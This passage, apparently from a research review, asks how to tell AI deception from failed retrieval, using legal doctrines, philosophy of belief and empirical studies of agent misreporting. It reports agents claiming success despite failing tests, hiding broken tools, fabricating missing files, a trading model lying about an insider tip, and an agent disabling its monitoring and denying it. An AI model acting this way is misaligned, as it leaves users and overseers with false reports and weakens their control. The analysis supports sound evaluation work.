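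An agent can also show some of these tendencies and not others. Suppose it goes back to repair the parser test, then reports that all 41 tests passed on the earlier run, but gives the right number of failures when asked directly. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows for "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. Such cases may be more common with language models than with people, because a change of wording can alter a model's answer so much. A labeller who has to choose between "knew" and "did not know" will sometimes have to pick a label that the behaviour doesn't support, so it would be better to record what the agent did with the fact.

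### Reading belief from behaviour

The functional idea can be made exact in small games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, work with definitions that refer only to behaviour:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.
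- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to choose the other policy.
- Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is and can defend or retreat. A second player, the target, sees this move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 points if the target does not attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Its best policy is always to defend, and the target's best reply is to attack only if it sees a retreat.

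A weak signaller therefore earns 2 points by defending, but would earn only 1 by honestly retreating. The target does not attack, just as it would not if it had observed a strong signaller, whereas it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. So it falsely believes the signaller is strong. The signaller also has the required intention, because a weak signaller would retreat and earn the extra point if the target were certain not to attack.

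The signaller defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has observed its type. The definition still classes it as deceptive, because the third condition requires only that the signaller not believe the false statement. A coding agent that writes "all tests pass" whatever the log contains would likewise believe neither that the tests passed nor that they failed, so whether it deceives would depend entirely on its intention.

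The definition also leaves premise 3 unresolved, because "observed" is ambiguous for a language model. In a game, the designer decides what each player observes, but a model's observations could be everything in its context or only what it takes up. An agent might overlook the failing lines but would have reported them if it had taken them up. If observing means taking up, the agent believes that the tests passed, and its report is an honest mistake. If observing means having the lines in context, the agent wrote the same report despite observing the failures, so it does not believe that the tests passed and meets the third condition for deception.

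The test for intention is more useful because it depends on more than the log. It considers whether the agent would still report the failures if the user were certain to accept the work anyway. But the result may depend on how much time the agent has to adapt. In these games, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A model might do this within a session, by reasoning about the user, or only after further training. Suppose a model developed a habit of reporting success because graders believed its reports. That habit would look intentional if further training counts, but not if only changes within the session do. Sahbane and colleagues tested their definitions by checking every possible situation in two very simple games, and they acknowledge that this may be intractable in larger ones.

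### What courts count as knowledge

Courts regularly have to decide what someone knew without direct access to the person's thoughts. They have developed several standards that do not require actual knowledge, and some closely resemble the availability criterion.

*Constructive knowledge* is what a person would have known after making reasonable enquiries. Someone who buys a house may be bound by a neighbour's registered right of way without having looked at the register. The rule encourages buyers to check the register and protects people who relied on it. The availability criterion is in effect a rule of constructive knowledge, since the failing line was in the agent's context and the agent should have used it. Such a rule is sensible for deciding whether the work met the required standard, or whether the company that supplied the agent should pay for the damage. But constructive knowledge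 does not show an attempt to mislead, and courts do not normally treat a failure to enquire as fraud.

English law distinguished deceit from carelessness in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power. The company needed official consent, which the directors took for granted and the authorities largely refused. An investor who had bought shares sued for deceit and lost, because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Carelessness alone is not enough, although the lack of reasonable grounds for a belief may be evidence that the speaker never held it.

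Recklessness in this sense applies to agents better than constructive knowledge does. An agent that reports a test result without trying to find it out is reckless, but one that misread the log is not. The standard also prevents speakers from escaping liability by deliberately not forming an opinion. An evaluator must still decide whether the model had a belief, but no longer has to show that it believed the opposite of what it wrote.

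The doctrine of *wilful blindness* treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as no less culpable than those who know it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

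The agent that filtered the output of the code checker Biome and then announced "All clean" may have been trying only to save space, as agents often do when output is long. To count as wilfully blind under the Supreme Court's standard, it would have to have believed that there were probably errors and chosen the filter to avoid seeing them. Wilful blindness therefore replaces one claim about the model's mind with two others that are no easier to prove. The concept is most useful when an agent states both openly in its reasoning, for instance by writing that the full log will probably contain failures and that it would be better not to open it.

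*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned what an organisation knows. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law requires for such sums. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeal court approved this instruction. Otherwise a company could avoid its duties by dividing the relevant information among its staff.

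*Collective knowledge* has a counterpart in systems with several agents. For example, one agent may run the tests and see three failures, while a second summarises the work as complete and a third tells the user that everything passes. The system had the information, and it seems fair to hold its operator responsible for the false report, but the third agent may have honestly relied on a bad summary. Combining knowledge in this way works for duties to report, but courts have been warier of using it to prove intent to defraud. For the same reason, an evaluator can't combine facts from several contexts and attribute them all to the model that wrote the last message.

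### Indifference to truth

Recklessness suggests a possibility between lying and error, and it matches one of the histories of the test report, in which the model wrote what a finished task calls for without regard to whether it was true. This kind of speech is usually called bullshit, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter doesn't have to think he knows the truth, whereas a liar does, because he is trying to lead people away from it. An article in Prospect quotes Frankfurt's comparison of the liar and the honest speaker to players on opposite sides of the same game. Both respond to the facts as they understand them, while the bullshitter disregards the facts.

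Frankfurt does attribute one deception to the bullshitter: in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, he argues that the bullshitter hides that the truth of what he says is of no central interest to him. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to language models and concluded that the models are indifferent to the truth of their output. They call speech "soft" bullshit if it is merely indifferent, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead people about what he is up to. Soft bullshit needs neither belief nor intention, so it remains possible even if the functional reply fails. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a later rebuttal in Times Higher Education, responds that the argument misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt's philosophy, which had a moral purpose.

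The charge of indifference, applied to everything language models write, is hard to reconcile with how closely their answers usually follow the context. When the context contains a single document, current commercial models nearly always adopt its claims, and a speaker whose answers depend that heavily on the evidence is not indifferent to it in any practical sense. Indifference is more plausible as a description of particular models on particular kinds of report, where it can be measured.

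Liang, Hu and colleagues did this with a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). A customer asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, and the prompt states either that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks it, or that no information is available. They compared a small model, Llama 3 8B, with a version trained to satisfy users through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people rate highly. The table shows how often each version claimed that the product had the feature.

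| What the prompt gives the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information on the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant's claims contradict a fact in its context, so the availability criterion would count them all as deceptive. To find out what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability it gave each answer. They concluded that training had made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had confused the model about it. That is a reasonable interpretation, though the multiple-choice answers show only that the model had stored the knowledge.

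They summarise indifference in a single number, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where p is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked directly, y is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and r is the correlation between the two across many cases. An honest speaker's claims follow its beliefs, so r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A speaker who always asserts the opposite of what it believes has an r near −1, and the index is again near 0. If claims have nothing to do with beliefs, the index is near 1. Training raised it by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

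The index is based on the assumption that a liar always says the opposite of the truth, which real liars seldom do. Suppose a coding agent sees 50 logs with failures and 50 without, and gives "all tests pass" a probability of 0.1 in the first group and 0.9 in the second. It reports every clean run truthfully and deliberately hides the failures in 40 of the 50 runs with failures. The correlation between these probabilities and its claims is then 0.33, and the index is 0.67. If the agent hides the failures in 49 of the 50 runs, the index rises to 0.90, so the agent appears more indifferent to the truth when it is in fact concealing more failures. If it hides them in all 50, its claims never vary and the index is undefined.

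This also affects the high scores for two commercial models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, on a second set of scenarios. Liang and colleagues calculated these scores only from cases in which the prompt contained bad news about the product. If a model's beliefs are similar in nearly all of these cases, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims can be close to zero whatever its attitude to the truth.

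In the shop test, a completely indifferent assistant would praise the product equally often whatever the prompt contained. After training, the rates in the three rows were 97.8%, 84.5% and 67.9%, so the facts still made a difference, though a much smaller one than before. These rates can't distinguish weak interest in the truth from frequent concealment. How the agent handles the evidence may help more. A coding agent that writes "all tests pass" and pastes the failing log underneath is probably not hiding anything, whereas one that deletes the log first has acted as though the user might find the failures.

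## Experiments that label reports by the facts in context

An agent's actions can show that it registered a fact that its report hides. In the best-known deception experiment, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as the trading agent of a simulated company and gave it an insider tip, which is private information that traders may not legally use. The model had also learned that management disapproved of insider trading. It made the trade anyway and gave its manager a different reason.

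The tip appeared close to the report, in a scenario that *LH-Deception* describes as high-pressure and only a few turns long. The set-up also gave the model a motive to deceive, because an honest report would have admitted to something management had condemned. The researchers called the false reason strategic deception.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so how often it lied in 2023 matters little now. The experiment's design is still useful because the model acted on the tip before it wrote the report.

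### What an action shows about uptake

A model can't trade on a tip it has overlooked, but it might buy the same shares for some other reason. Researchers can find out how often that happens by running the simulation again without the tip. If the model buys the shares in a proportion p₁ of runs with the tip and p₀ of runs without it, then the tip caused at least this share of the purchases in the first group:

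1 − p₀ / p₁

Suppose the model buys in 80% of runs with the tip and 5% without. At most 5 of every 80 purchases would have happened anyway, so the tip caused at least 94% of them. In those runs, the model must have processed the tip in some form. Shkolnikov's coin machine would fail this check because it trades equally often with and without a tip.

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent that repairs the parser after a failing test and then reports that all 41 tests passed in that run. If the agent rarely opens the parser file after a log with no failures, the edit is good evidence that the log line showing the failure influenced it. The edit is evidence about this session, whereas a retrieval benchmark can only estimate how often such models miss such lines.

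An action shows only that the model registered the part of the fact that the action depends on. To buy the shares, the model needs to register that their price will probably rise, but not who said so. The coding agent may open the parser file because the log mentions it, without registering how many tests failed. The action also shows this only for the moment when the model acts. In a long session, the software may clear or summarise the tip before the model writes its report, though this is unlikely in a scenario of a few turns.

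A harder problem is that the model may act on the tip without representing it as the reason for the trade. When the manager asks for a reason, the model may then write what trading reports usually contain, such as a remark about market trends. People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own choices. In the trading experiment, the model normally had a scratchpad for private reasoning, which can help show whether its explanation was sincere. If the model used the scratchpad to plan the trade around the tip and then to plan to give the manager another reason, its report would be very hard to explain as an honest mistake.

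A model's report can also contradict what the model itself did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring and then denied it to the user.

### Agents with broken tools and missing files

The trader had something to hide from the start. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* tests agents that have merely failed at a task. It gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and arranged for a tool to be broken or a file to be missing or useless. A manual review removed any explicit pressure from the prompts. The study defines deception by comparing two verdicts on the same task:

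Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, τ is the full record of what the agent did and observed, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent deceives under this definition whenever its report indicates success and its record shows failure. The definition does not depend on the agent's beliefs or intentions, so it covers an agent that overlooked an error message as well as one that hid the error.

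GPT-5 applied the labels, including those for its own responses. The averages below cover all 11 models.

| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reading tools | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| File does not answer the question | Answering without reporting the problem | 76% | 55% and 90% |
| Unreadable file next to a readable decoy | Answering from the decoy without disclosing it | 54% | 2.5% and 90% |
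| No download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30% and 97.5% |
| No download tool | Fabricating the file | 22% | 5% and 42.5% |
| File does not exist online | Not reporting the failed download | About 60% | 0% and 82.5% |
| File does not exist online | Fabricating the file | 45% | 0% and 70% |

The 200 tasks are divided among five types, so each type has about 40 tasks, and a rate near 50% within one type has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. The large differences between models are probably real, but many of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

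The study also reports that agents fabricated answers to follow-up questions about the missing file in over 90% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on this measure when it had no download tool, although it failed to report the download problem in only 30% of tasks. The measure therefore seems to cover mainly agents that had already failed to report the problem, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all agents that fabricate an answer.

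In some of the session logs, it is very unlikely that the agent missed the fact. One agent searched a document for a dose of the drug Xarelto, and others searched for different figures. Their code printed results such as "Dose found: None" and "Extracted value: None", and the agents then answered confidently. The printed lines were short, recent, and directly relevant to what the agent had just searched for. None of the conditions that made models miss facts in the retrieval experiments seems to apply.

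In the decoy tasks, the agent's actions also provide evidence. The agent could not open a presentation, but the same folder held a text file with a similar name. An agent that tries the presentation, gets an error and then opens the text file has responded to the error. If it doesn't report the switch, the omission is hard to explain as a retrieval failure, though the agent could still have taken the text file for another version of the same document. An agent that listed the folder and opened the readable file first may never have received an error. The judge saw the task, the document's content and the final response, so an evaluator would need the session log to tell these agents apart.

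Fabricating a file looks even worse, since the agent writes a document under the requested name and then reads it back as if it had downloaded it. An agent that does this has apparently registered that the file is missing, because it would have no reason to replace a file it thought it had. But writing a substitute need not involve deception. GPT-5 often wrote one too, but it nearly always stated that the content was synthetic, which the study counted as honest. The difference between GPT-5 and the other models therefore lies in what they disclosed.

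GPT-5 always reported the problem when the file did not exist, but it did not report 72.5% of the failed downloads when it had no download tool or 62.5% of the failures when the reading tools were broken. OpenAI had trained it to admit certain kinds of failure, and this pattern again suggests that it learned to handle particular situations.

The answer format explains part of these results. Many tasks asked for a single option from a list or a short data structure, which left the agent no place to mention a broken tool. Removing the format requirement reduced unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Some of what the study calls deception therefore came from following the required format, but the remaining cases are more troubling because the agents had room to report the failure and did not.

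Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced the rates by a similar amount, from about 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. An agent that reports a failure under the new instruction can clearly use the error in its context. This makes it less likely that the agent failed to retrieve the error in the original runs, but does not rule it out, because the instruction may also have made the agent check its tool results more carefully. Control questions, which ask for the fact separately, have the same problem.

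In the download tasks, the agents had to fetch a file and then do something else with it. Without the second task, unreported failures were 20 percentage points lower for DeepSeek, 14 for Kimi K2 and only 2.5 for GLM-4.5. For at least the first two, having a later task seems to make agents less likely to report an earlier failure. Fabrication did not fall, and it rose by five or six points for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

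### When nothing announces the failure

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests two causes that involve no aim to deceive. Training favours answers that look complete, and agents may treat tool failures as minor glitches because these often appear only as a brief line of text after a single step. These suggestions are in tension with the study's own descriptions of "deliberate concealment", but they can be tested.

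*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) provides evidence on the second cause. After a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response envelope (the structured wrapper around a tool's result) signalled the failure, for example with an error status. Agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly.

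When a tool fails without signalling an error, its output may look like an ordinary result. If a customer database returns an empty list, the query may have failed, or there may be no matching customers. The agent has to infer which, so the failure barely meets the definition of an available fact, and sometimes doesn't meet it. An evaluator who broke the tool knows why the list is empty and can easily forget that the agent doesn't.

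Adding one sentence to the prompt, which named a state for the agent to report when a tool fails, reduced dishonest responses by a factor of about ten. The same sentence worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks. None of the nine production prompts that the study audited told agents what to do when a tool fails. An agent set on hiding its failures would presumably not become honest so easily, so much of this behaviour looks like a default that nobody had corrected.

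The two studies' results still differ for agents that do receive an error. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, the tools returned error messages, but most agents did not report them. The strict answer formats may explain some of the difference, and a line of error text may be a weaker signal than a status field. The studies are also nine months apart. Testing the same models with every combination of signal and answer format could settle the matter.

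Fewer failures in real coding sessions consist of a single line. Of the unfaithful claims Yang and colleagues found, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one session, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and wrote "Done." But it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the user's pull request (a proposal to merge changes) tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. To notice the problem, the agent had to compare where it had pushed with the branch the pull request tracked.

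In another session, two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete." Its code was meant to restore a database's indexes, but for tables whose keys already had several columns, it stopped before checking whether the indexes existed. The tests did not cover that case, and no error was printed. The agent seems to have taken the two passing tests as proof of more than they covered. Experiments with planted errors show more clearly what happens after a plain failure, but the most common problem in ordinary work may be careless inference from partial success.

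### Long sessions read by an auditor

*LH-Deception* moves further away from planted errors. A model works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a fictional start-up, from a market analysis to a launch plan. GPT-5-mini plays a supervisor who reviews the model's work and allows up to three attempts at each task. On average, half of the tasks come with a disruptive event. In one such event, investors threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. The model's motive is therefore to satisfy the supervisor, often under extra pressure.

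After the session, GPT-5 reads the history and labels each round as deceptive or not. Over 20 sessions per model, the average share of deceptive rounds ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. GPT-5 labeled most cases as falsification, which includes invented facts and outside information presented as the company's own. Concealment and evasive wording were less common.

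Many of these labels apply to claims that contradict no fact in the context. In one session, Qwen3 attributed 33% of customer departures to problems with other business software and cited a feedback file that contains no such percentage. The false citation is a serious fault, but the file gives no conflicting figure, so the claim is unsupported rather than contradicted. The motive is also unclear, because the board was demanding proof that the product was ready for large companies and Qwen3 used the invented figure to acknowledge that it was not.

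The auditor's instructions require a plausible intent to mislead for advantage, which sounds stricter than the availability criterion, but the study infers that intent from the situation. Because the events make deception rewarding, the study counts a deviation related to the event as strategic falsification rather than hallucination. However, a model under pressure can still make ordinary mistakes. The auditor also has to give a definite verdict in borderline cases, and the lowest level on its severity scale for deception includes "plausible honest oversight".

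If incentives caused most of the false statements, the rate should rise with the pressure. The study varied the pressure while keeping the type of event the same:

| Pressure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.8% ± 15.2 | 20.7% ± 5.8 |
| Medium | 58.2% ± 7.5 | 35.6% ± 11.1 |
| High | 64.7% ± 10.9 | 38.0% ± 6.7 |
| Critical | 50.6% ± 13.6 | 47.8% ± 7.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. For DeepSeek V3.1, the difference between low and critical pressure is nearly three standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is fairly good evidence that pressure matters. For GPT-4o, the rise from low to high pressure is only about one standard error. The drop at critical pressure is even smaller and could easily be chance, so there is little need for the study's explanation that extreme events prompt GPT-4o to remind itself to be honest.

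A second version of the simulation concerns a student hackathon with a budget of $15,000, where the disruptions include uneven volunteer shifts and a clash with a careers fair. Deception rates for the three models tested rose by 21 to 25 percentage points, to 89% for GPT-4o, even though little was at stake. The nature of the task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the stakes. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the label picks up some stable difference between them.

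Ability may partly explain that difference. Models that needed more attempts to finish the tasks tended to deceive more often (a correlation of 0.72). *LH-Deception* suggests that weaker models struggle to satisfy the supervisor and resort to deception. But weaker models also lose track of files and make up details for no purpose, which would produce the same correlation.

The length of the sessions makes the problem worse. For the four models compared, an auditor that could read the full history gave deception rates 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points higher than one that judged only the step after an event. The study takes this as evidence that some deception becomes visible only over a long session, which is likely true of some cases. But the extra history also lets the auditor compare a statement with facts from many rounds earlier, the facts a model is most likely to miss.

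Humans mostly agreed with the auditor. Three experts labelled 155 rounds, and the agreement between their labels and GPT-5's was 0.732 on Cohen's kappa, which is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50%, a kappa of 0.732 corresponds to agreement on about 87% of rounds. The auditor could also tell some errors apart. In one session it excused a small arithmetic slip but flagged a figure inflated tenfold with a false formula to support it. The labels are therefore reasonably consistent. They are weaker evidence of intent, because the auditor saw only the model's outputs and not its reasoning.

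The best evidence of uptake in these sessions comes from responses to feedback. The supervisor asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number whenever it cited a document from an earlier round. Two rounds later, Gemini claimed to have "internalized" the requirements for traceable citations, and then cited an earlier document without its round number. The study describes this as a change from making mistakes to "intentionally hiding the truth". Gemini evidently took up the feedback, since it mentioned the requirements. But there is no evidence that it noticed its new citation broke the rule, and a model that promises to follow a rule may still fail to follow it.

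### Facts left out of the answer

Omissions are harder to interpret than false statements, because every summary leaves out most of what happened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

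OpenAI classifies tests in this area as tests of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests with coding tasks and a broken search tool under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. These names do not establish a model's motive.

The effect of the Codex instructions makes a retrieval failure a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, as with the agents told to report anything unusual. Another possible cause is training that shortens the models' output, which might also shorten their reports. OpenAI advertises that both models get better results with fewer output tokens.

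An evaluator could test whether brevity explains an agent's omissions by checking which facts it leaves out. Suppose an agent mentions 90% of the important successes in a session but only 50% of the equally important obstacles. A general preference for short reports would not explain the gap, although a habit of describing finished work might. If the agent leaves out both kinds equally often, there is little reason to suspect concealment. The agent's actions can also show that it registered an obstacle, as when it searches three other folders for a missing file and then builds a replacement.

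Anthropic described a different kind of omission in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluation told the model that it could use a search tool whose results the user would not see. The tool returned fake reports that, amid a scandal, Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. Claude left this out of its answer. The card also describes cases in which the model omitted worrying instructions after a failure in the software around it. Anthropic calls all of these instances isolated.

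Claude probably noticed such startling news in fresh search results. It also had an obvious possible motive for withholding the news, which embarrassed the company that made it and came from a source the user could not see. But the reports were false, so the only relevant fact in its context was that the search had returned them. A careful assistant might reasonably hold back an unconfirmed scandal about any company, though it would do better to mention the reports and say it could not confirm them. Repeating the evaluation with the same story about another company would help show whether Claude was being cautious or protecting Anthropic.

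Anthropic then monitored the model's internal features and sampled text from it in a persona other than the assistant. These methods can give better evidence than the answer alone of whether the model took in the news. Motive is harder to infer from them because, according to the card, the model's internals conflate role-play with deception. An active "deception" feature could mean that Claude was withholding the news from the user or that it treated the whole scene as fiction.

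The table below ranks these cases by how well they rule out a retrieval failure. A higher rank does not mean that deception was more likely. For example, an agent that invents a file ranks above Claude's omission because inventing a file is harder to explain as a retrieval failure, whatever the motive in either case.

| Case | Where the fact was | Evidence of uptake | How well it rules out retrieval failure |
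|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trader | A tip a few turns earlier | The model traded on it | Very well |
| Decoy or invented file, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* | An error or missing tool earlier in a short task | The agent found or wrote a substitute | Well, if the log shows a failed attempt |
| Invented figure, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* | A search result of "None" just before the answer | The agent's own code printed it | Well |
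| Claude Opus 4.5 omission, Anthropic | Fresh search results | The news was prominent and surprising | Fairly well |
| GPT-6.2 omissions, OpenAI | An obstacle met during the work | Added instructions reduce the omissions | Partly |
| Contradictions in long sessions, *LH-Deception* | Files and feedback, sometimes many rounds back | Mostly the auditor's inference | Poorly |
| Unsignalled tool failure, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Nowhere stated, so the agent had to infer it | None before the agent receives a signal | Hardly at all |

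## Tests that separate concealment from failed retrieval

An evaluator who has saved the exact input that produced a false report can rerun the model on copies of that input, changing one thing in each copy, to see which changes make the false report disappear. In the examples below, the coding agent has reported that all 41 tests pass, although its context contains the line "3 failed, 38 passed".

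### Asking a control question

The simplest experiment is to ask the model for the fact directly:

1. Copy the context as it stood just before the agent wrote its report, so that the copy does not include the false sentence.
2. Replace the request for a report with a neutral question, such as "How many tests failed in the last run?"
3. Ask it 20 or more times, in several wordings, each time in a fresh copy.

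If most answers are wrong, the model has trouble retrieving the fact even on request, which is enough to explain the false report. If nearly all are right, the fact was legible and the model can retrieve it when asked. The copies should leave out the false report because a model that sees its own earlier mistake may repeat it to stay consistent.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of this type. Each of its 1,500 examples has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false, and neutral questions about the same proposition. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief, so it cannot have lied. If the answers agree, a definite statement under pressure that contradicts them counts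 as a lie. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60), so the test evidently measures something other than knowledge.

Most MASK prompts require the model to recall a fact from training, but one of the six groups of prompts gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user a different story. Ren and colleagues ask no belief questions for this group because the facts are already in the context. MASK therefore relies on the availability criterion for facts in the prompt. This is a reasonable shortcut when the prompt is short, but it leaves MASK with no control questions that test retrieval from context.

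Ren and colleagues also checked their labels by removing the pressure and asking GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is less impressive than it sounds because a model that always said it had lied would have matched about 67% of these labels, given that GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all examples and was honest in 21.8%.

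### How a control question can mislead

A control question can prompt the retrieval it is supposed to test. "How many tests failed?" shares a word with the log and points the model to the relevant part of the context, while "Summarise your work" does neither. Shared words can make a large difference to retrieval in a long context, as they did for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that answers the control question correctly may therefore still have failed to retrieve the information when it wrote its report.

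An evaluator can reduce this problem by starting with questions that contain few hints. For example, "Is there anything the user should know before merging this?" mentions neither tests nor failures. If the agent reports the three failures in reply, it is hard to argue that a request for a report gave it too few cues to retrieve them. If it mentions them only when the question names the tests, failed retrieval remains a possible explanation.

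The model can also answer the control question falsely. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one entry that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning telling it to avoid that entry, for either an outrageous reason (the model hates humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have exploited Einstein's name). The models usually obeyed. The table shows how often they gave the inserted reason when asked afterward why they had left the entry out.

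| Model | Outrageous reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In the other cases, the models made up explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B's results are hard to explain by failed retrieval. It dropped the expected entry over 90% of the time with either reason, and it could evidently find the plausible reason in most cases. The outrageous reason was partly in capitals and should have been easier to find, but the model disclosed it only a quarter as often as the plausible one.

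This still doesn't prove concealment. The model may have left the sentence about hating humans out of its explanation because it had not written that sentence and treated it as someone else's text. "Why did you do that?" is also harder to answer than "How many tests failed?", because it requires the model to identify the causes of its own behaviour, which models and people often get wrong. An evaluator should ask what the log contains, and ask about the agent's reasons separately.

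### When the control question is easier than the original

A control question can also be too easy. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* gives 16 models a list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres". One person can reach another through a chain of contacts, but only if every link is on the list. The model has to say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last when one link is missing. A follow-up question in the same conversation covers a stretch half as long that includes the same gap. The correct answer to both questions is no.

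The study's "deceptive behavior score" is

δ = √(δ₁ × δ₂)

where δ₁ is the probability that the model gets the full question wrong and the shorter one right, and δ₂ is the same probability when the questions ask whether one person *cannot* contact another. The idea is that the short question reveals what the model believes and the long one what it chooses to say.

But a model that finds long chains harder will show the same pattern. If it guesses on both questions, it scores 0.25, and if it guesses on the full question and always gets the short one right, it scores 0.5. With ten people in the chain, GPT-4.1 scored 0.269 and GPT-4o scored 0.280, close to the score for guessing on both. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.617, so something besides guessing on the full question must have contributed. o3-mini and o4-mini scored zero. Scores were much lower in a control that repeated the full question. But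 according to one description, the repeated version also supplied the missing link, which would change the correct answer and make the comparison hard to interpret.

The study concedes that this score cannot rule out guessing, and adds a "deceptive intention score":

ρ = ½ log[(a / b) × (a′ / b′)]

Here a is the share of correct answers on complete chains and b the share on broken ones, while a′ and b′ are the same shares for the reversed questions. A model that only guesses does equally well on both kinds of chain and scores zero. A model with a positive score leans towards treating chains as complete. The two scores tend to rise together as chains get longer, which the study takes as evidence of deception.

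A model that habitually assumed a nearly complete chain was complete would also score higher on both measures, even if it had no wish to mislead anyone. The models' reasoning looks more like this kind of shortcut than a plan to mislead. In the study's 40-person chains, the reasoning that led to contradictory answers was less than a quarter of the usual length for the full question, though there was almost no such difference with the reversed wording. In one case, Qwen3-235B listed a non-existent link as "given" and moved on. When two models were told that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, their answers shifted towards yes but the behaviour score hardly changed, so the contradictions seem to have depended mainly on the length of the chain.

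A control question for the coding agent should be as difficult as the report it had to write. If the report had to combine results from four logs, a question about one of them is too easy.

### Confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has trained models to answer a standard control question. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved and states whether its answer did so. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

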